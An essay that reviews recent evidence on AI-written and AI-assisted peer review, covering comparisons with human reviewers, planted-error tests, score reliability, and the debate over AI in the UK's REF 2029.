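Reviewers at a huge conference are often inexperienced or short of time, so it may not be difficult for AI to write better reviews than they do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with much stronger human ones. These came from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays experts from other universities to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The reviewers must read the entire paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the service, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

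The study covers all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. The papers range from statistical analyses to purely qualitative work. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the guidelines that the human reviewers had used. The second time, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones.

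In King and Worthington's main results, GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area of reviewing. King and Worthington had expected the AI to win only in some areas. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs, without knowing which review was which. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors, too, preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases.

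An AI judge might favour AI reviews for reasons unrelated to quality, and much of the study's design addresses this problem. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company so that no model assessed reviews written by a closely related one. Because models can also prefer AI-written text in general, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, which should remove the AI's lead if it comes from style. A fluent review can also impress a judge while saying little about the paper, so they checked each review's claims against the manuscript. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. The former editors provided a further check that did not rely on an AI judge.

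These checks make it hard to dismiss the AI reviews' lead as an AI judge's preference for AI prose. However, a lower error rate does not always mean fewer errors. If an AI review has a third of the error rate of a human review but makes three times as many claims, the author receives just as many wrong claims.

Rewriting a review in another style also doesn't change how much it covers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than a single human reviewer did, but that this lead largely disappeared after adjusting for length. rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive, so it was fair to reward breadth there. But an editor deciding whether to publish might find two paragraphs about the one important flaw more useful.

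King and Worthington note that they did not measure whether the papers improved when authors revised them. An author could follow a thorough, accurate review and add six extra analyses without improving the paper's argument. King and Worthington also did not measure what would happen if the whole system switched to AI reviews, and comparing reviews in pairs cannot detect some of the effects. If every journal relied on the same model, for instance, a paper that fell into one of the model's blind spots would be misjudged everywhere, whereas today a rejected author can hope for a different reviewer at the next journal.

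The study drew criticism within days. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, called the method flawed and thought the paper raised a more basic question about what science is for. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, was more sympathetic. He saw a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, though even this goes slightly beyond the evidence, because nobody measured the improvement. He would leave the decision to publish with an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. His distinction between improving papers and deciding whether to publish them is sound. The study concerns only the former, as rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal.

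### AI feedback on human reviews

A conference can also use AI to improve the reviews that people write. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this with a randomised trial that selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 for AI feedback. Random selection makes the trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey or a comparison of finished reviews.

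A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a mid-2024 model, privately sent reviewers suggestions an hour after they submitted a review. It was designed to pick out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer, for example, had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and paper authors never saw them. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

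In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. That sample favoured the feedback, because it was drawn from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions.

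The feedback also lengthened authors' replies by 6% and reviewers' answers to them by 5.5%. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement. They may be right, but longer replies are also more work for people who are already short of time. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

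The trial provides good evidence that AI feedback makes some reviews clearer and more specific, but no evidence that it leads to better decisions. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings because the researchers let it do so only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage from the paper. They set these limits to guard against the mistakes of a 2024 model, and might safely loosen them for a current one.

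### Why other comparisons came out differently

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok were much less favourable in a 2026 study in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, which compared ChatGPT's reviews with human ones for 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points of substance. Rajakumar and co-authors concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but "lacks insight, critical judgment, and contextual awareness".

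A study at a cardiology journal had more mixed results. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to review 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted and half rejected. Two investigators rewrote these reviews and the 77 original human reviews in a single format to hide their origin, and two editors then rated them. The AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria, including precision and balance. They matched the journal's decision on 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers, a difference too small to mean much with so few manuscripts.

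Matching the journal's decision is also an imperfect test. The editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, which gives the human reviewers an advantage. But the models could search the web, and all 40 papers have since been published somewhere. If some were already out when the models reviewed them, a model could have found the published version.

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Gemini model on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts and advised against using AI in review, but both models date from 2024. Even models of the same generation can differ widely. On the website of *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, the developers report that GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the top-rated human review for 48.6% of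 papers, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

But a weak model cannot be the whole explanation, because older models have also done well. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on submissions to the BMJ, which has the same publisher as *BMJ Open*. An experienced editor gave the AI reviews an average of 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews 2.7. These early results cover only five submissions and rely on one editor's opinion. The full study will cover 200 submissions. The team used a single prompt for every submission, so elaborate prompting does not explain the result either, even though it clearly helped at AAAI.

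The results probably depend at least as much on what the researchers measured. AI reviews tend to be rated higher when a judge compares one AI review with one human review as pieces of writing, on qualities such as coverage, clarity and constructive suggestions. They do less well when judged on insight or compared with a group of reviewers.

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, asked authors in the life sciences to compare one AI review of their manuscript with all its human reviews, typically three. The 109 authors who rated them preferred the human reviews on every quality except clarity and politeness, on which the two were rated about the same. The authors knew which review was the AI's, and the AI tool, qed, was an early version. Still, two of the three researchers had founded the company behind qed, so they had no reason to want this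 result. Comparing one AI review with all the human reviews is also the relevant test for a journal considering replacing all its reviewers, but it sets too high a standard for a journal that wants to add a fourth opinion or can find only one reviewer.

No study has varied the model, the prompt and the measure separately on the same manuscripts, so how much each contributes is unknown. The best recent systems probably give written advice on a draft that is at least as good as a typical human reviewer's. The evidence on verdicts is much less consistent. The cardiology reviews never recommended acceptance or even minor revisions, whereas GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of the 137 papers in a test that Verma led. The AAAI organisers avoided this problem by not asking for a verdict.

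### Waiting times, isolated authors and bad reviewers

Speed is the most obvious benefit. In the cardiology study, the human reviews took a median of 17 days to arrive and the AI reviews took between two and six minutes, although the human reviewers were not working for most of the 17 days. Editors also lose time looking for reviewers. At five Elsevier journals, reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 but only 30.9% in 2017, according to figures that Porsdam Mann and colleagues collected. Turner describes how he and his co-authors revised a paper about AI in peer review in less than a week, then waited months because at least one reviewer had stopped responding.

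To avoid these delays, the medical journal *NEJM AI* intends to reach decisions within seven days, based on opinions from an associate editor, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), an editor-in-chief's account of the pressures on journals.

An AI review saves time only if it replaces a human review or lets an editor stop waiting for one. At AAAI it did neither, and some respondents complained that the long AI reviews gave them more to read. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether speeding up steps in peer review leads to faster decisions. Advocates who promise both extra scrutiny and less work for reviewers need to explain which work people would stop doing.

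Authors with few colleagues could gain more from AI reviews. A researcher in a large department can ask a colleague to read a draft, and academics at Harvard and several other institutions can have paid experts read it through rapidPeer. A researcher who works alone at a small university often has nobody to ask. An AI review now costs very little, and the AI can explain its criticisms in the author's own language. Help with writing matters too, because in one experiment cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, readers rated the same scientific content lower when the English seemed non-native.

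There is demand for AI feedback. In an earlier survey that Thakkar and colleagues describe, 57.4% of 308 researchers found feedback from GPT-4, a 2023 model, helpful. Among the authors whom Lemberger and colleagues surveyed, checking their own work before submission was the most popular use of AI, while journals run mainly on AI reviews attracted little interest. Private checking requires no change in journal policy, and authors can ignore bad advice without justifying themselves to an editor. However, none of these studies shows that isolated researchers benefit more than well-connected ones, who can use the same tools.

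AI reviews could also protect authors from careless or hostile reviewers. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 58% of 1,106 researchers said they had received an unprofessional review. Human reviewers also favour prestige. At one computer science conference where reviewers could see the authors' names, papers by famous authors had 1.63 times the odds of a favourable recommendation, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. A model has no rival project and does not get tired, though it may favour famous names because of its training data. Hiding the names, as AAAI does, reduces that risk for both human and AI reviewers.

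Some AAAI respondents valued the AI review as a safeguard of this sort. If a reviewer rejects a paper because it lacks a comparison with earlier methods, and the AI review discusses that comparison, the area chair has a reason to check the paper. This works only if the human review is independent of the AI one. In a recent survey that Verma cites, more than half of the researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. If a careless reviewer pastes in a model's opinion without declaring it, the area chair has two AI reviews, one of which looks like a human expert agreeing with the other.

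## The case for keeping the judgement with people

Many researchers would keep AI out of these judgements, but for different reasons. Some think researchers owe one another human judgement, however well a model performs. Others have no objection in principle but want automated assessment tested for the harms that matter before anyone uses it. Good test results should satisfy the second group but would do little to persuade the first.

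### What peers owe one another

The argument from principle starts with accountability. Research assessment decides careers and the use of public money, so somebody should answer for each decision. An editor who rejects a paper signs the letter, passes on the reviewers' reasons and can reconsider if the author shows that a reviewer misread a table. A model has no reputation to lose, and the company that built it never agreed to defend its assessments. A reader commenting under Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) compared AI assessment with insurers' opaque systems and thought it would make "a mockery of the idea of peer review".

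Researchers' consent also matters, and they accept verdicts they dislike partly because people who know the field reached them, under rules the field helped to write. A department that loses money can at least see that its peers made the decision. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), last updated in November 2026, defines the exercise as "a process of expert review", and the panels consulted their subject communities on the criteria.

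Reviewing also trains the reviewers. A doctoral student who reviews a paper has to decide whether the controls are adequate, and can then compare that judgement with those of more experienced reviewers. Reviewing also changes a field's standards. If enough reviewers start to ask for larger samples or shared data, authors start to provide them. If models did most of the reviewing, fewer researchers would get practice at judging papers, but researchers would still have to notice when a model went wrong.

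### Testing before automating

The fullest statement of the conditional view is a position paper from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They set two conditions for any automated system: it must preserve the variety of expert opinion that peer review brings together, and it must not let authors easily raise their scores without improving the science. They argue that current systems meet neither condition, and report that having a model rewrite a paper was enough to raise its AI scores. Even if a system met both, they would not consider it ready for full automation until researchers had settled who is accountable when a review fails, how much oversight to give up for speed, and how to check that automation improves the outcome.

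Baumann and colleagues' evidence on variety comes partly from 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection tool had labelled as fully AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the reviews of different papers were. The difference was small, with an average similarity of 0.486 among the AI reviews and 0.467 among the rest. They found a larger difference when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI agents wrote them, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews. The AI reviews also repeated phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

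This shows that AI reviews are more alike, but not that they miss the same flaws. The measure reflects wording as well as content, so two AI reviews could raise different problems in the same style and still look similar. However, the gap widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so formulaic summaries are not the only cause.

Baumann and colleagues take a narrower position than their paper's title suggests, asking for rigorous tests of particular tools for particular tasks. They cite the AAAI pilot as support because participants regarded the AI reviews as a complement to human ones. But the AAAI system wrote complete reviews, which Baumann and colleagues' own rule does not yet allow. Supporters of the pilot could reply that adding a labelled AI review with no score is one of the safer ways to run the tests they call for.

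Some funders have taken a similar position. Ufi, a British charity that funds technology for vocational training, says in its guidance, *Using AI*, that assessors may not use generative AI until the charity has resolved its concerns about transparency, confidentiality, invented content and intellectual property.

*Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* is a UK government document for a scheme in which applicants review one another's proposals. It bars reviewers from giving the proposals to any AI model, and confidentiality is the only reason it gives. A grant application contains unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot shares those ideas with a company without the applicant's consent. Confidentiality is therefore a strong argument against public chatbots, but a much weaker one against a model that a funder runs on its own computers. It is weaker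 still for published articles, although publishers' copyright can still restrict their use.

### What British universities think, and what they do

The fullest evidence on attitudes in Britain comes from *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), a report by Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol and three co-authors. Research England, which manages the REF team, commissioned it. According to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, the researchers examined the use of generative AI at 16 long-established and newer universities, held focus groups, interviewed 16 pro vice-chancellors (senior university managers), and surveyed nearly 400 academics and professional services staff.

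For each use of AI that the survey asked about, a majority of respondents were strongly opposed, with shares ranging from 54% to 75%. Times Higher Education reports that two thirds strongly disagreed with universities using AI to help assess their own outputs before submission, and three quarters with REF panels using it to assess outputs. Eighty-six percent disagreed with panels using AI to assess impact case studies. The most popular use was helping universities develop those case studies, which only 23% supported.

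Respondents were more hostile to AI in the panels' grading than in universities' internal reviews, which fits the argument from principle. But more than half strongly opposed each use, including some that involve drafting documents rather than judging research. Many respondents seem to dislike AI anywhere in the REF, so the survey does not separate support for human judgement from this general dislike. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer.

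Watermeyer says the opposition came mainly from the arts, humanities and social sciences, and from people who did not use the tools. The pattern by field makes sense, because AI scores agree least with expert grades in the arts and humanities. The opposition among non-users is harder to interpret, because they may object because they don't know the tools, or avoid the tools because they object. Professional services staff were much more enthusiastic, as were people at the newer universities, which have less money to spend on the REF. Senior staff were also generally more favourable, though the pro vice-chancellors disagreed, with one calling AI "the future" and another suspecting a bubble.

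Meanwhile, some universities were already using generative AI to find evidence of impact and help write it up. Others were building their own tools for REF work, or using AI to review and score their staff's research. In *Generative AI and the REF*, Earney adds that many staff do not know how much their own university uses AI to prepare for the REF. Earney is a managing director at Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and co-authored the study. Some of the academics who strongly oppose AI scoring may therefore have had their own papers scored by AI without their knowledge or consent.

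Watermeyer himself reads the findings as a case for using AI more openly. He thinks it could be a "game-changer" that makes national assessment cheaper and fairer, but says it is not a complete solution and could create new bureaucracy. The effect on fairness is uncertain, because a cheap tool helps a university that cannot afford many internal reviewers, but a rich university can build a better one. Most interviewees feared that AI would entrench existing inequalities unless everyone had access to the same system.

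The report therefore recommends a shared AI platform for all universities, national guidance and a governance framework for AI in the REF. It also recommends that every university publish a policy on AI, train its staff and manage the security risks. Earney stresses that these policies should require staff to disclose when AI has helped to shape a submission. Lawrie Phipps, another of the report's authors, says participants agreed that human oversight must remain central. The report is much more favourable to AI than its survey respondents were, but it does not propose replacing the panels with a model.

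### The rules for REF 2029

The REF team published its final guidance on 11 November 2026. According to Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, panellists may not upload content to an AI tool or use AI to generate judgements on quality. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, summarises the approach as allowing AI only in internal administration.

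The two bans have different justifications. The ban on uploading protects confidential material, consistent with the confidentiality and information security agreement annexed to REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods*. Better security could one day make that ban unnecessary, but the ban on AI judgements would make sense even if the system were perfectly secure.

Assessors in some fields may consult citation counts but not AI scores. Roberts says the medical and physical science panels will use citation data, as will one subject panel in the social sciences, while the arts and humanities will use none. Thelwall's evidence suggests that AI scores match expert grades at least as well as citation counts do in most fields, so accuracy alone cannot justify treating them differently. A better justification is that researchers know far less about the biases of AI scores.

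The rules will govern judgements that panels make in 2029, after submissions close on 24 November 2028. The models available by then will be about three years newer than those the REF team could consider when it wrote the guidance. But fixing the rules early lets universities know how panels will judge their work before they decide what to submit.

Universities set their own policies for preparing submissions. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* permits AI for modelling possible submissions and for editorial drafting, but reserves all decisions on research quality and selection for the university's REF groups. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows staff to use AI to identify eligible outputs and draft outlines of case studies. At universities that also score their papers with AI, a model may influence which papers the panels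 see.

In December 2026, Catriona Firth, Research England's interim head of research environment, said the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI given the money at stake, according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026). She did not rule out change after 2029, but wanted any radically different method to be tested first, and to be both robust and "widely perceived to be robust". She thought perceptions might hold AI back more than the ability of the models, which is improving quickly. Research England would therefore need the consent of researchers and policymakers as well as good test results.

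Salmon reports that, at the same conference, Watermeyer and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute suggested the ban would become increasingly hard to sustain. That may be true, but the ban can still be the right rule for 2029.

If the REF is not the place to experiment, one alternative is a shadow exercise, in which models grade the same outputs as the panels, the panels don't see the results, and researchers compare the two sets of grades afterwards. This requires the panels' grades for individual articles, which the REF deleted after 2021. If it deletes them again before researchers have compared the grades, Research England will have to plan the next exercise without the best available evidence.

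### How much accountability there is now

People who favour AI can reply that the human system already lacks much of the accountability its defenders claim, and they are largely right about the REF. REF 2029 will publish general reports from the panels and the percentage of each submission's work at each star level, but no grades or reasons for individual articles. A researcher whose article gets two stars therefore has nothing to contest. Another reader of Times Higher Education complained that, because the panels leave no paper trail, trusting them is partly an act of faith.

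The REF's stated objective is to "provide accountability for public investment in research", which means that universities show the public what its money has achieved, not that panellists explain their grades to the researchers they have judged. The panels will publish an explanation of how they reach decisions, and researchers can dispute the criteria and the choice of panellists, but not individual grades.

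Journals and conferences do better, because they usually give authors reasons. But the reviewers are often anonymous, and reasons can make a decision look firmer than it is. When the two NeurIPS committees reached opposite decisions on a paper, its authors could presumably have received detailed and sensible reasons for either one.

The same arguments could equally support more accountability, such as having REF panellists record a sentence or two of reasons for each grade. A model could write such reasons at almost no cost, but they would help only if they explained the grade. Langfeldt and colleagues found stock phrases in ChatGPT's reports, which suggests that a model's reasons might not.

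The argument from accountability therefore supports setting conditions on AI assessment rather than banning it. A funder could publish the model and prompt it uses, take responsibility for the grades, and appoint people with the authority and time to overturn them. Researchers could then hold someone to account even though people had not read every paper. Giving these people enough time would be the most expensive measure, but an official who approves several hundred AI grades a day is formally responsible for them without being able to check them properly.

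### If AI became the better judge

If models eventually judged research more accurately than people do, many objections would become obsolete, including the complaints that AI misses weaknesses or gives nearly every paper three stars. There are no true grades to check against, so one workable definition of accuracy is predicting the average verdict of a large panel better than a single reviewer does. A model that did this would still need experts to supply the verdicts it predicts. Originality and significance depend partly on what a field values, which changes over time. People would therefore have to keep judging papers to set the standard, though a regular sample of the 185,594 outputs might be enough.

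A model that assesses today's papers more accurately than human reviewers could still be gamed, because authors will write differently once they know that a model is the judge. If every journal used it, the loss of variety in judgement could also mean that more good papers are rejected by every journal they try. Suppose that human reviewers at each journal wrongly reject 30% of good papers, independently of one another, and that authors try three journals. Only 2.7% of good papers (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would be rejected by all three. If every journal used the same model, and it wrongly rejected just 10% of good papers, the same 10% would be rejected everywhere, which is nearly four times as many.

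The same arithmetic also shows a disadvantage of human review. If each journal wrongly accepts 30% of bad papers, about 66% of them will be accepted somewhere within three attempts, compared with 10% under the shared model. Variety among reviewers therefore protects unusual good work but also lets more bad work through, and fields may reasonably differ on whether that is worthwhile. Variety matters less for REF grades, because each submission gets one official verdict and can't be resubmitted elsewhere.

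The argument from consent would still apply if AI assessment became more accurate, but it depends on opinions that can change. The REF-AI survey recorded what people thought in 2025, when few had seen a proper trial. If academics still objected after an open and successful trial, a funder would have to weigh their objection against the interests of the taxpayers who pay for the research. Academics have a good claim to be heard, since they do the work and live with the results, but it is hard to see why they should have a veto over a cheaper and demonstrably better method.

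Only the worry about lost skill gets stronger as the models improve, because a more accurate model gives people less reason to practise. How serious the loss would be depends on how much people learn by reviewing. The evidence so far suggests they may not learn much, since the attempts to train reviewers that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe had small effects that soon faded. Practice over many years may teach more than a short course, and it matters most at journals and conferences, where graduate students and junior academics do much of the reviewing. The risk of lost skill is a poor argument for keeping AI out of the REF, whose assessors are mainly senior professors who learnt to judge research long ago.

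## How reliable AI verdicts are when something depends on them

Whether AI scores are good enough depends on what people use them for. A government comparing whole departments can use scores that misjudge many single papers, provided the mistakes average out. An editor or a funder decides about one paper or application at a time, so each mistake affects an author or applicant. Even a fairly high correlation can therefore mean many wrong decisions.

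Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, can pay for 20, and picks the 20 with the highest scores. Assume that merit and scores both follow a normal distribution. A lottery would fund 4 of the 20 best applications on average. Scores that correlate with merit at 0.5 would fund about 9 of them (44%), and scores that correlate at 0.8 would fund about 13 (65%). A correlation of 0.5 is therefore much better than a lottery but still gives most of the grants to applicants outside the best 20. Using the scores only for triage does less damage, though a funder that discarded the bottom half unread would still lose about 22% of the best applications at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5% at 0.8.

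Human panels don't easily reach 0.8 either. If true merit is the average verdict of an unlimited number of reviewers, a score's correlation with merit is the square root of its reliability. For a single review at the Norwegian funders, that correlation is between 0.42 and 0.54, so 39% to 46% of the chosen applications would belong in the top fifth. Averaging three to five reviews raises that share to between 57% and 65%. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on about half of the accepted papers, implies a share of roughly 60%.

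A comparable figure for AI has to be estimated indirectly. In the biomedical test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed modestly with single experts. If those experts were about as reliable as typical journal reviewers, GPT-5's verdicts would have a correlation with merit of between 0.4 and 0.5. That is about the same as one human reviewer's and well below a panel's, which would make GPT-5 a reasonable second opinion. Funders do not usually let one reviewer decide alone, and on these figures they have no reason to let a model do so.

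### Steady scores are not always accurate

"Reliable" can mean that a model gives a paper the same score every time, that it agrees with other models, that it agrees with experts, or that it finds the real flaws. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a program that gave every paper three stars would be perfectly consistent but would find no flaws.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested six models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4, on 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to the system that reviews papers for the main language technology conferences. When they repeated the reviews with the four models that anyone can download, the correlation between the models' scores and the human scores typically changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 for a given prompt. Individual papers' scores could still have changed between runs, because those changes could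 cancel out in the overall correlation.

The wording of the prompt made a much larger difference. GPT-5.4's correlation with the human scores averaged 0.25 across five prompts but reached 0.38 with the best one. Hatzel and colleagues could identify the best prompt only because they had human scores to compare the model's scores with. A journal using a model on new submissions would have to guess which prompt works best or run a similar test first.

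Both figures are also biased in the model's favor, because each AI score was matched with whichever human review came closest to it. Scores from human reviewers of the same paper, compared without that advantage, had a correlation of 0.26. A harder test is how far the AI scores were from the average human score on a five-point scale. A constant score of 2.5 for every paper would have been off by 0.68 points on average. Only two of the six models did better, and only slightly, even with the prompt that gave them their highest correlation. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.69. Its scores gave some indication of which papers reviewers preferred, but they predicted a paper's average human score no better than the constant did.

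### Two hundred articles from leading journals

Authors seldom choose which model reviews their paper, so it matters whether different models reach the same verdict. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current models to review 200 articles that 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, had published in 2026. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

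The overall figure of 75.6% describes none of the four models well, because three gave nearly every paper a bad verdict and the fourth usually didn't. Each model wrote 200 reviews. The harshest recommended major revision or rejection in all 200, and the most lenient did so in 35. Since there were 605 such recommendations in total, the other two models must have made them in 92.5% of their reviews on average.

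Although every article had passed review at a leading journal, that isn't enough to count all 605 verdicts as mistakes. A published paper can still have serious flaws, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that a second panel might have rejected many of these papers. Reviewers at such journals also often ask for major revisions in the first round, and a model that has learnt to write like them may do the same. This only partly excuses the verdicts, because the published versions already include the changes made in response to reviewers. A more basic problem is that the set contains no rejected papers, so the verdicts can't show whether a model is harsher on weak papers than on strong ones.

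Some of the findings hold whatever the articles deserved. With rates as far apart as 17.5% and 100%, at least one model must have missed the correct rate by more than 41 percentage points. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each of the same manuscripts, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. A reviewer should have found the planted flaw even if the original article was imperfect.

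Other tests have found models too lenient. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, gave 137 manuscripts from an open dataset to six OpenAI models. GPT-5 and o3, a 2025 reasoning model, accepted roughly 67%, about as many as the human reviewers, while the other four accepted more than 98%. Matching the human acceptance rate is weak evidence that a model agrees with reviewers about individual papers. Two judges who each accepted 67% of papers at random would agree on 56% of them.

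These results don't contradict Hamroun's, because the models, papers and instructions all differed. If a model ranks papers well but is too strict or too lenient, a journal could correct for this by moving its acceptance threshold. This doesn't work if the model gives nearly every paper the same recommendation.

### What models find when someone plants an error

Planted errors are a cleaner test of AI reviewers than verdicts are, because the researchers know which errors a good reviewer should find. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue for testing AI reviewers this way instead of scoring them on how closely they imitate human reviews.

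The most detailed test so far is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a slightly misquoted value from another paper, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. AI models reviewed the preprints, and models from three companies then judged whether each review had caught each error. The table shows the share of the astrophysics errors that three 2026 models found, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

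| Model | One-sentence prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

If a journal tells reviewers only that they may "use AI", the AI may catch anywhere from about an eighth to three fifths of such errors. The long prompt helped the weaker models a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.5. Two small models that other researchers had adapted for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

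Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics, where GPT-5.5 found about a fifth of them. Zubeldia and colleagues built their own system, Skepthical, which has to download the cited papers and compare them with what the author says about them. It found 47% of the misrepresented citations. Overall, Skepthical found 71% of the astrophysics errors, more than any other system. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81% of the errors and Skepthical found 77%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the models already hold more information about the machine learning literature, so looking papers up helps less.

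Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only definite claims of error, not vaguer criticisms or matters of opinion, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the harsh verdicts in Hamroun's study. A model's claims that an equation is wrong can be fairly accurate even if its judgments about whether the paper needs major revision are poor.

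Omissions in a paper are harder to spot than mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. This gap is worrying because authors who leave out an inconvenient result give a reviewer nothing to check.

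Human reviewers have not done well on such tests either. In the 1998 experiment, they found two of eight weaknesses on average. In another experiment from the same year, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a made-up manuscript. The best AI systems have found a higher percentage of errors, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison is rough.

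Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Teo and colleagues used AI to write 1,164 contradictions into conference papers, one at a time. AI reviewers were more likely to catch those close to a paper's main claim than those in minor details, which is reassuring. But people who read a sample of 50 judged that about a third did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. A model might detect such an error from the awkward transition. Real errors usually lack this clue, because the author built the rest of the argument around them.

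### Sound papers and important papers

Reviewers also have to judge whether a correct paper matters. Respondents at AAAI complained that the AI reviews did this badly. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than paid experts', but they list a failure to reward novelty among other researchers' worries.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, provide the most direct evidence. They had GPT-4o referee papers presented at two major finance meetings in 2024, and tested whether its scores predicted publication in the field's top three journals over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' reputations. This predictive power came from the scores for correctness and exposition. The scores for originality and significance did not predict publication, even when the model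 was given a guide that stressed importance. The same split appeared with accounting papers and with GPT-5.

GPT-4o's training data ended before the 2024 conferences, so it could not have included how well the papers did. But the choice of papers may have made the model look worse than it is. The organisers of both meetings had presumably selected interesting work, so differences in importance may have been small and hard to predict. A test on ordinary submissions, including dull ones, would be more convincing.

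Lu and colleagues recommend that people judge a paper's contribution and that the model do the technical check. The evidence supports giving people the first task more than it supports giving the model the second, because current models miss many planted flaws.

Preiss and Yang's comparison of AI and expert reviews in health research suggests that AI has more trouble judging significance than novelty. Limited practical impact or limited international significance made up 27% of the reasons experts gave for marking a paper down, but only 6% of the reasons given by the model, a small one from 2024. The model's reasons concerned the amount of evidence much more often than the experts' did. Incremental or uncertain contributions made up similar shares, 12% for the model and 14.5% for the experts. It may be easier for a model to judge that a study adds little to earlier work than to judge that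 few doctors will ever need the result.

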